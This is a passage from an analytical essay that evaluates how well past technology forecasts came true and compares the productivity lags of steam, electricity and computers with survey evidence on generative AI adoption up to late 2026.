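Every method the team tried tended to produce large errors, even though the team had made the task somewhat easier by leaving out earlier products whose sales the model could not sensibly fit, reasoning that a manager would do the same. Averaging several analogies worked better than relying on the most similar one, but using more than five or six brought little extra benefit. The team's later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting* (2014), still recommends putting formal models, rather than unstructured judgment, at the core of such forecasts.

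Green and Armstrong, by contrast, found that combining analogies reduced accuracy, from 46 per cent when they used each expert's closest match to about 40 per cent when they pooled all 210 analogies the experts had rated. The results may differ because the forecasts were of different kinds. Averaging growth rates can cancel out errors, but outcomes such as a strike and a settlement can't be averaged. People who compare AI with earlier technologies usually want a growth rate or a date, so the electronics study is the better guide for them, and it is evidence against relying on the computer alone.

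Analogies also supplied only part of each sales forecast. Most researchers advise taking *p* and *q* from earlier products but estimating *m*, the size of the market, from surveys, population figures or managers' judgment. A company then uses the analogy to estimate how fast a known product might reach that market. Goodwin and colleagues included smartphones in their test, but they forecast only how many people would buy one, not what buyers would use it for.

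### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and came true) to 5 (baffling). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

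About 45 per cent of the predictions passed. The judges gave their highest ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, the "pervasive business use of computers", satellite broadcasts to homes, and various uses of lasers. They gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Albright sorted the list into nine fields. Predictions about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, and no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Albright thinks these predictions did better because by 1967 anyone could see that the technologies had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, the kind of trend Moore had extended two years earlier. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more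 accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

The 80 per cent figure needs some caution. The hundred predictions all came from one book and average about eleven for each of the nine fields, so a few different verdicts would change the figure noticeably. Some predictions were also easy to get right. Many businesses already used computers in 1967, and "pervasive business use" did not specify what they would use them for.

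Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about their list. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of its estimates, which might mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, resolves this ambiguity with another passage in the book, where Kahn and Wiener gave 25 additional "less likely" innovations even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If they considered all hundred main items likelier than these, they must have given each a probability above 83 per cent, almost twice the share that came true.

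*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was a much broader study. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose the documents, which included reports from the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Mullins's team extracted 761 usable forecasts made at least ten years ahead and could check 435 of them. For most forecasts, success meant that the event happened within 30 per cent of the predicted interval, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

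About a third of the forecasts succeeded, including 37 per cent of those about technology and 18 per cent of those about the economy. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten years. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those made by asking experts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from one study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so their low success rate may reflect the weakness of that study rather than of the method.

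Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, which her team estimated would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The statistics do not support this for expert opinion, which had a success rate below 21 per cent. The team tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and when the test did not show that it did, they took this as evidence that the method did better.

The same study scored 32 predictions from *The Year 2000* and found 12 successful, or 37.5 per cent, somewhat below Albright's 45 per cent. The two projects used different rules and covered different parts of the book. Such differences can easily change hit rates by this much, even when the forecasters are equally skilled.

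Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know how well people forecast when they are not famous for forecasting, and described the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction. Its scorers marked each prediction about technology as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated how far it departed from what people believed at the time.

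Of the predictions made at least thirty years ahead that could be clearly judged right or wrong, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, Clarke 14 out of 24 and Heinlein 1 out of 17. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and photographs and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

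Karnofsky considers this a respectable record for people who put little effort into their predictions. He acknowledges that he had an interest in the answer, because he has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that long-range forecasts are worthless. He also reports worse results for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, those for 2009 were true about as often as false, but those for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true.

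Military forecasters seem to have done better than any of these writers. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems, and judged them quite accurate by several measures. Karnofsky's summary gives an overall accuracy rate of 76 per cent. Armed forces plan their equipment decades ahead, so some of these predictions may have described projects that were already funded.

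### What a hit rate can tell us

All these percentages depend on how hard the predictions were. Some of Heinlein's correct ones were nearly worthless, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. We know what guessing would have scored in Green and Armstrong's experiment because each question had a fixed number of answers. Most long-range forecasts have no such baseline. A 1967 poll of educated people about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would have provided one, but nobody seems to have conducted such a poll.

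Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed the main scoring studies, including the one Mullins did for Muehlhauser's employer, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. He found the random-guess benchmarks that Mullins and Fye used unconvincing. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, and getting half their predictions right is a good result if they gave each one even odds but a poor one if they were nearly certain.

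Many forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made the second forecast true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The 1964 forecasters also predicted that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Mullins's team assumed that they must have misunderstood the forecast.

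Scorers can also disagree about the same text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of them matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb had. Ten is a small sample, but if three in ten scores can change with the scorer, a difference of a few points between two forecasters means very little.

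### Capability, timing and use

Arb's scorers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for those about capability, so subtracting one from the other gives the totals for the rest.

| Writer | Capability | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
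| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on capability, even Heinlein, who was poor at both. This is the most direct evidence on the question in any of the scoring studies, and the gap is too large for a few disputed verdicts to explain. But the result depends heavily on Clarke, who made most of the predictions, many of them about the details of rockets. The capability predictions may also have been easier.

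A recent forecast about AI fits the same pattern. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI's development. He predicted ever larger models, popular chatbots and AI assistants, and an internet divided into hostile camps by AI-driven propaganda and censorship. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but judge those about its social effects mostly wrong about the direction of change. Kokotajlo conceded this in a discussion with one of them.

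Their praise is credible because they disagree with most of what Kokotajlo now expects, and so is his concession, which went against his interest. But they judged the forecast as a whole without scoring each prediction, and they did so in 2025, before the period it covered had ended. The result also suits their own view that social effects are much harder to predict than capabilities. Hindsight selection is a problem here too, since people discuss this essay, out of all the forecasts about AI from 2021, partly because so much of it came true.

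Narayanan and Kapoor add examples that do not depend on Kokotajlo. They write that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, but that this had not happened. Few expected that so many users would take chatbots as companions, or that some would suffer mental-health crises after talking to chatbots that agreed with everything.

Mullins's data provide the best evidence on timing. After her team set aside twelve extreme cases, 236 of the remaining 423 predicted events (56 per cent) had eventually happened, but only about 150 had happened on time. Forecasters were therefore much better at predicting that something would happen than when. Part of this difference is automatic, since a population that keeps growing, for example, will eventually pass almost any figure someone names. For the main forecasting methods, the events that did happen missed their predicted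 dates by five to ten years on average. Forecasters were about as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same. The general record therefore gives no reason to move every AI forecast later or earlier, although Kurzweil's record suggests discounting the dates of someone who habitually expects things too soon.

Uses are sometimes as easy to predict as capabilities. Kahn and Wiener's best predictions included the business use of computers, and Asimov's included reading on phone screens. Both involved work people already did or habits they already had. The social forecasts that failed were more often about what large numbers of people would choose to do or how institutions would respond.

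Part of the gap may also come from what each sort of forecast needs to succeed. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. A prediction that they would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be common by then failed. Similarly, one working system is enough to prove that AI can draft a contract, but whether most lawyers will rely on it also depends on clients, courts and insurers.

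## How long computers and earlier technologies took to raise productivity

The delay between a machine working and most people relying on it also appears in national statistics. Economists track it with labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which should rise when people use a labour-saving technology well. They have enough data on steam, electricity and computing to estimate how long the rise took and how large it was. People who expect AI to take decades to raise productivity usually have these three cases in mind.

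### Solow's paradox and the surge of the 1990s

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years, yet productivity growth had collapsed. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined, grew by about 1.4 per cent a year in the United States from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989, according to the economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

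Economists offered three explanations for why productivity had disappointed: the statistics missed the computer's benefits, enthusiasts had oversold it, or the benefits needed more time. The first had some merit, since a telephone desk that took airline bookings at any hour helped customers without raising measured output. But David doubted that mismeasurement could fully explain the problem, because productivity had also been disappointing in industries whose output was easy to count.

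Productivity growth then picked up in the late 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 1.36 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.54 per cent from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43 per cent from 1996 to 2001 (cited in the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, 2003). Productivity doubles in about 51 years at the first rate and about 29 at the last. The surge continued into the early 2000s and then faded. From 2007 to 2019, while smartphones and cloud computing spread, growth was only about 1.5 per cent a year, according to official figures.

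### How factories changed from steam to electricity

David argued in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that the delay before computers raised productivity was normal, because electricity had taken about forty years to do the same. His argument depends on what changed inside factories after they began to use electricity from dynamos, the machines that generate it. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the change in detail.

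In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to smaller shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The system turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. They replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, for example, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some companies gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a department could stop on its own, or work late without turning the shafts in the rest of the building.

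This "group drive" typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so even a quarter off the fuel bill lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called "unit drive". With no shafts overhead, they could place machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also run cranes anywhere in the building, let in daylight through the roof, and move or repair one machine without stopping the others. New factories could be lighter and single-storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

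Engineers knew of these advantages by 1901, but most factories took another two decades to get them. Around 1900, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, about 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. The factory figures include motors used in the older arrangements, and nobody collected comprehensive data on unit drive alone. From debates in engineering journals and the design of machine tools, Devine infers that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

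The large rise in productivity came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions.

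Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. Their old factories still worked, and tearing them down to save a little coal made no sense. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models. Cheap electricity from regional power companies became widely available only after about 1914.

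David and Wright add a cause that had little to do with electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to use labour efficiently just as they were building new plants. In an earlier statistical estimate, David and Wright attributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3 per cent yearly growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to unit drive. The technology thus seems to account for a little less than half of that growth, even in the standard example of a delayed technological payoff.

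### The computer as a second dynamo

In 1990 the microprocessor was about twenty years old, as were the first power stations in 1900. David later compared how far the two technologies had spread. Computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers had therefore spread about as far as electric power had in factories soon after 1900.

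Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in price statistics, objected that computing power had become cheaper so much faster than electricity that the older case was no guide. David replied first that the price of computing services, including software, fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993, while the price of electricity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. Second, and more importantly, the need to rebuild had held factories back, not the price of power, and cheaper electricity did little to speed up the rebuilding.

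His account of office computers suggests a similar delay. In the 1970s companies could buy machines designed for one job, such as producing contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced them in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but that flexibility also created work and expense. Someone writing a business letter now had to deal with formats, style sheets, backups and repairs, and owning a personal computer could cost a company ten times its purchase price. Many companies gave personal computers to their employees without changing how departments worked together, much as early factory owners had attached motors to the old shafts.

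David thought the parallel showed that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed with computers. He denied that it predicted a surge in productivity or the date of one, and he thought the close numerical matches between the two cases were most likely coincidences. The surge that began in the mid-1990s is therefore consistent with his argument but does not confirm a forecast. It was much shorter than the period of rapid growth that began in American factories in the 1920s, which by his and Wright's account lasted into the 1970s.

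### What each technology added to growth

Dates alone do not tell us how much a technology contributed. Crafts estimated this for steam, electricity and computing with growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of an economy among its sources. With simplified symbols, his formula is

*g* = *s*ₜ*k*ₜ + *s*ₒ*k*ₒ + *γa*ₜ + *φa*ₒ

where *g* is the growth of output per worker. The subscript *t* marks the new technology and *o* everything else. Each *k* is the growth of one kind of capital per worker, and each *s* is the share of national income that the owners of that capital receive. Each *a* is the growth of total factor productivity in one part of the economy, and *γ* and *φ* are the weights of those parts in output. The technology's own contribution is *s*ₜ*k*ₜ, from people using more of it, plus *γa*ₜ, from producers supplying it more efficiently.

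Crafts calculates this for British steam engines between 1870 and 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from the engines was 2.2 per cent of national income, so the first part is 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. He estimates the second part from the falling cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives a saving of about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Over forty years that is about 0.05 points a year. The engines therefore contributed 0.14 points a year, and railways another 0.07.

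The table compares the periods in which each technology contributed most. The electricity figure comes from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001). The lag for computing is the time from the microprocessor to the start of the surge.

| Technology | Starting date | Peak period | Lag | Peak contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years | 0.38 points |
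| Electricity, United States | First power stations, 1881–82 | 1919–29 | About 40 years | 0.98 points |
| Computing, United States | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | About 25 years | 1.79 points |

Steam took the longest to raise productivity and contributed the least. Before 1830 it added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in 1830 British water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. James Watt's design cut the coal needed to produce one horsepower for an hour from about 30 pounds to 12.5, but only the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century cut it to 5 pounds. At steam's peak, railways accounted for 0.26 of its 0.38 points, so most of the gain came from a complementary invention that Watt's patent did not cover.

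The figures in the table are less comparable than they look, because electricity's includes 0.7 points for the gains factories made by reorganising around unit drive, while the other two exclude such indirect gains. Without them, electricity added about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raised computing's contribution before the mid-1990s by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without it, computing added about 0.5 points a year from 1974 to 1990, which is still more than steam added in its best period and close to electricity's average from 1899 to 1929.

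The figures also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology, since people would have used something else. Crafts cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon. The stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8 per cent a year from 1974 to 1990, but it accounted for only 1.0 per cent of income, so it could add only about 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. Including software, communications equipment and efficiency gains among computer makers brought the total to nearly 0.7 points, about half of all growth in output per hour. By this calculation, the productivity statistics had reflected computers' contribution all along. David had already answered a similar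 argument by Sichel, pointing out that it did not explain the collapse of total factor productivity. Crafts and David can both be right, because computers may have contributed a normal amount while something else caused the collapse.

Growth accounting also casts some doubt on how closely the 1990s resembled the 1920s. In the figures for 1996 to 2001, computing contributed 1.79 points, of which 1.02 came from companies buying more equipment and 0.77 from the industry producing it more efficiently. If reorganised offices had become more productive, as reorganised factories had, the gain should have raised total factor productivity in the rest of the economy, but that component fell from 0.61 points in the early 1990s to 0.47. Two years earlier, Crafts had used data in which a similar component more than doubled, to 1.13 points, and had taken this as a likely sign of reorganisation. The later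 figures use revised data and include the recession year of 2001, so they do not rule out reorganisation, but a conclusion that changes so much in two years is a weak basis for forecasting AI.

### The Industrial Revolution as a method of invention

If steam contributed so little before 1830, it cannot explain the Industrial Revolution's importance. British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and by 0.75 per cent a year over the next four decades. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the period was "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the method as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products.

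Growth accounting cannot attribute the gains from better research methods to any machine. If those methods led to a new dye in 1860, the gain appears in the chemical industry's productivity, decades after the methods improved. A forecaster who measures an industrial revolution by steam's 0.38 points therefore leaves out what Crafts considers its main effect. He thinks AI might be the basis of another industrial revolution if it makes research more productive.

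### The productivity J-curve

Growth accounting also depends on statisticians counting everything that companies invest, and they miss much of what companies spend on learning to use a new technology. If a company buys a computer, the national accounts record an investment. If it pays staff to spend a year redesigning its procedures around the computer, the accounts record their wages as a cost but usually don't count the new procedures as output. David pointed out that this omission causes little error while such spending stays in proportion to output. When a new general-purpose technology makes the spending rise faster than output, measured productivity falls below its true level.

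In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting level. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce 10 units a year. For the next two years, ten of them redesign the company's work instead of producing, so average output falls to 9 units per worker. In the fourth year all 100 are producing again, and the new procedures let each produce 11 units.

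| Year | Workers redesigning | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the new procedures at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,100 | 11 | 11 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the second year and rises by 22 per cent in the fourth. But the workers produce something of value throughout, and the true improvement is 10 per cent.

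The statistics later overstate productivity. Creating the procedures reduced output by 200 units. If comparable assets earn 20 per cent a year, 40 of the 100 extra units in the fourth year are an ordinary return on that investment. Statisticians who don't know about the investment will attribute all 100 to higher total factor productivity.

Some evidence suggests that companies made hidden investments of this kind in computing. Early studies found that computers seemed to earn far higher returns than other equipment. Most of the excess disappeared once researchers accounted for training, skilled staff and reorganisation, which suggests that the early studies had counted returns from those things as returns from computers. Investors also valued companies with many computers well above the cost of their physical assets.

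The J-curve can too easily explain away disappointing figures, though, because measured productivity would dip in the same way if the ten workers spent two years on a scheme that failed. David warned that companies in such a transition do waste resources on "blind alleys". Since a dip alone is no reason to expect a later rise, anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures for AI needs separate evidence that companies are investing in reorganisation and that the early reorganisers are gaining from it.

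### Three cases and a disputed category

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes from past general-purpose technologies that their effects typically unfold very gradually. The lags in the table seem to be getting shorter, from at least 80 years to 40 to 25. Kishtainy expects that, if computing is any guide, AI will affect productivity faster than the earlier technologies did.

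A trend through three points is weak evidence, and this one depends on the starting dates. Watt improved an engine that Thomas Newcomen had introduced in 1712, and companies could buy a UNIVAC from 1951. If we count from the first commercial machine, the peak period began after about 138 years for steam, 38 for electricity and 45 for computing, which makes computing slower than electricity.

All three cases were also chosen in hindsight. Economists study the delay before electricity raised productivity because it eventually did. In the 1950s enthusiasts promised that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, but no comparable surge in productivity followed, so nobody lists its lag beside electricity's. Observers of electricity in 1900 and of nuclear power in 1975 could both have said that the gains were still to come.

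A larger sample that included disappointments would help, but economists have not settled which technologies count as general-purpose. Lists include the waterwheel, the laser and even the factory system. David and Wright worry that the concept may be "getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, quote a review that called the concept one of the most successful memes in economic history. They use it too, but accept that its boundary is fuzzy. For example, they exclude aircraft, which some scholars include, because aircraft engines have too few kinds of use.

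Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is not a general purpose technology, because it has many uses but was not widely used. In a US government survey covering 2017, 2.8 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning, and in 2019 AI jobs made up at most 2.4 per cent of vacancies in any industry. They also argue that AI mostly replaces older software that could still do the work, and that it improves through joint advances in algorithms, chips and data. They prefer to class it as a "large technical system", a kind of infrastructure like the internet.

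Their adoption figures predate ChatGPT and can no longer support the claim that few businesses use AI. The argument about substitutes would also exclude steam, because water power was a close substitute for it for sixty years after Watt's patent, yet hardly anyone would drop steam from the list.

Vannuccini and Prytkova's point about delays is harder to dismiss. Electricity was delayed because its users had to rebuild their factories, but they think AI has been delayed mainly because its producers had to obtain data, hardware and skilled staff. If they are right, the forty years that factories took to reorganise are a poor guide to how long AI will take, even if AI turns out to matter as much as electricity.

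That difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on the category, because the three technologies were slow for different reasons. Steam needed better engines and a science of heat that explained why high pressure saved coal. Electricity worked well enough by 1900, but old factories were still worth keeping and power from central stations was expensive. Computers at first made up too little of the economy's capital to have much effect, and companies had to learn how to organise work around them. The length of a past delay reflects all its causes together, so a forecaster has to judge separately which of them apply to AI. Some causes could not have been foreseen from the technology. An engineer in 1900 who understood electric motors perfectly could not have known that a war and new immigration laws would help bring on the productivity surge of the 1920s.

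## AI's spread and measured effects beside those of the computer

ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to language models, came out in November 2022, so economists have about four years of evidence on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. That is too short to expect anything like the factory surge of the 1920s. But economists were surveying AI users within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas the US government first asked Americans whether they used a computer at work in 1984, more than thirty years after companies could buy one.

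### Adoption compared with the personal computer

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) adapted the government's 1984 questions about computers to ask about generative AI. More than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answered in August and November 2024. By August, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, nearly 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI. The Harvard Gazette (2024) compared this with 20 per cent for the personal computer after three years and for the internet after two.

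The two technologies spread through workplaces at about the same speed. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25 per cent of workers used a computer in their jobs, and in 2024 about 27 per cent used generative AI in theirs. AI's lead in overall adoption came from use outside work. Bick and colleagues suggest that price and ease of use explain this lead, since a computer was expensive and anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Younger, better educated and better paid workers adopted both technologies first. Women were more likely than men to use computers, because secretaries got them early, but less likely to use AI.

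Counting from the IBM PC's release in 1981 makes the computer's spread look faster than it was, because the 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to large machines that companies had installed long before. AI had a different advantage, since its first users already owned the phones, laptops and internet connections it runs on, which the computer's first users had to wait for.

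The often-quoted 40 per cent is out of date. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, revised the figure for late 2024 to 45 per cent. The researchers have continued the survey and publish the results in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported the results for May 2026.

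| | August to November 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | 1–7% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

All four measures fell over the summer of 2026, with workers' use of AI down by nearly five points. Each survey covers roughly 3,000 workers, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, but holidays or a change in who answered might. Comparing one August with the next avoids the seasonal problem. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put adult use at 54.6 per cent in August 2025. That was 10 points higher than a year earlier, and use rose by about 6 points in the following year, so it is still growing, but more slowly. The tracker's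 team estimates that AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time the PC took.

### Counting firms, workers and hours

Businesses seem to be adopting AI much more slowly than their staff. According to the Census Bureau's latest figure, from early December 2026, 25.0 per cent of American business establishments use AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Six months earlier, businesses had predicted a figure 2.3 percentage points lower.

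The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes the trend hard to interpret. In September 2023 it asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and 3.7 per cent said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the share jumped from about 10 to about 18 per cent in November 2025, when the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked whether businesses use "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term replaces AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, hopes that this will not confuse anyone. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent between February and October 2026, while the wording stayed the same.

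*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms and 41 per cent of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. A survey of executives put the figure at 78 per cent. The three figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 18 per cent is a Census figure that counts every firm equally, whether it is a corner shop or a bank with 50,000 staff, whereas the 78 per cent weights each firm by its number of employees. The weighting matters because firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 per cent of American firms but employ 56.2 per cent of workers, according to TechInformed. The 78 per cent is therefore the share of workers whose firms use AI. Many of these workers don't use it themselves, while other workers use AI that their employer doesn't know about.

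How often people use AI matters as much as whether they do. In August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A writer can make AI look established or marginal by choosing the first or last of these figures. In 1984 the government asked a yes-or-no question about computers, so AI can be compared with the PC only on the crudest measure, whether people use it at all.

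### The dispute over diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating such numbers as evidence of rapid diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. They also dismiss a popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. It compares a free product with subscription services such as Netflix, and covers only two months, too short a time for users to change how they work.

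They had earlier objected to the comparison with the PC because AI is far cheaper to try and because the comparison ignores how much people use it. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that the survey's first results implied AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, and that productivity might rise by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting. The group also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but individual doctors use ChatGPT without waiting for approval.

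Both sides cite figures on doctors' use of chatbots, but the figures differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor use an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The AI Futures Project uses a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A gap that large must come mainly from differences in who answered and what they were asked, so neither figure is strong evidence of how widely doctors use AI.

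The objection about price holds when early adoption is taken as a sign of how much people value AI, because people will try almost anything that is free. It does not hold for forecasts of how fast AI will spread, because a low price is a cause of faster spread. The objection about intensity is sound, but nobody can resolve it because the 1984 survey did not ask how many hours people spent at their computers.

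The history of the early computer supports the AI Futures position that a technology can be important while it accounts for few work hours. ENIAC's first major job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, at a time when the share of American work hours spent on electronic computers was practically zero. National productivity, however, depends on what the average worker does, so a few lawyers or doctors who use AI boldly barely affect it. The disagreement is therefore partly about which effects each side wants to forecast. The boldest users are more informative for someone worried about what governments or AI companies might do with AI, while the share of work hours spent using AI is more informative for someone forecasting economic growth.

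AI Futures also gives figures for the use of AI by lawyers, programmers and officials, and predicts that they will never be lower. The tracker does not follow those professions separately, but the share of all workers using generative AI was 40.7 per cent in November 2025 and 40.5 per cent nine months later.

### Time saved and output

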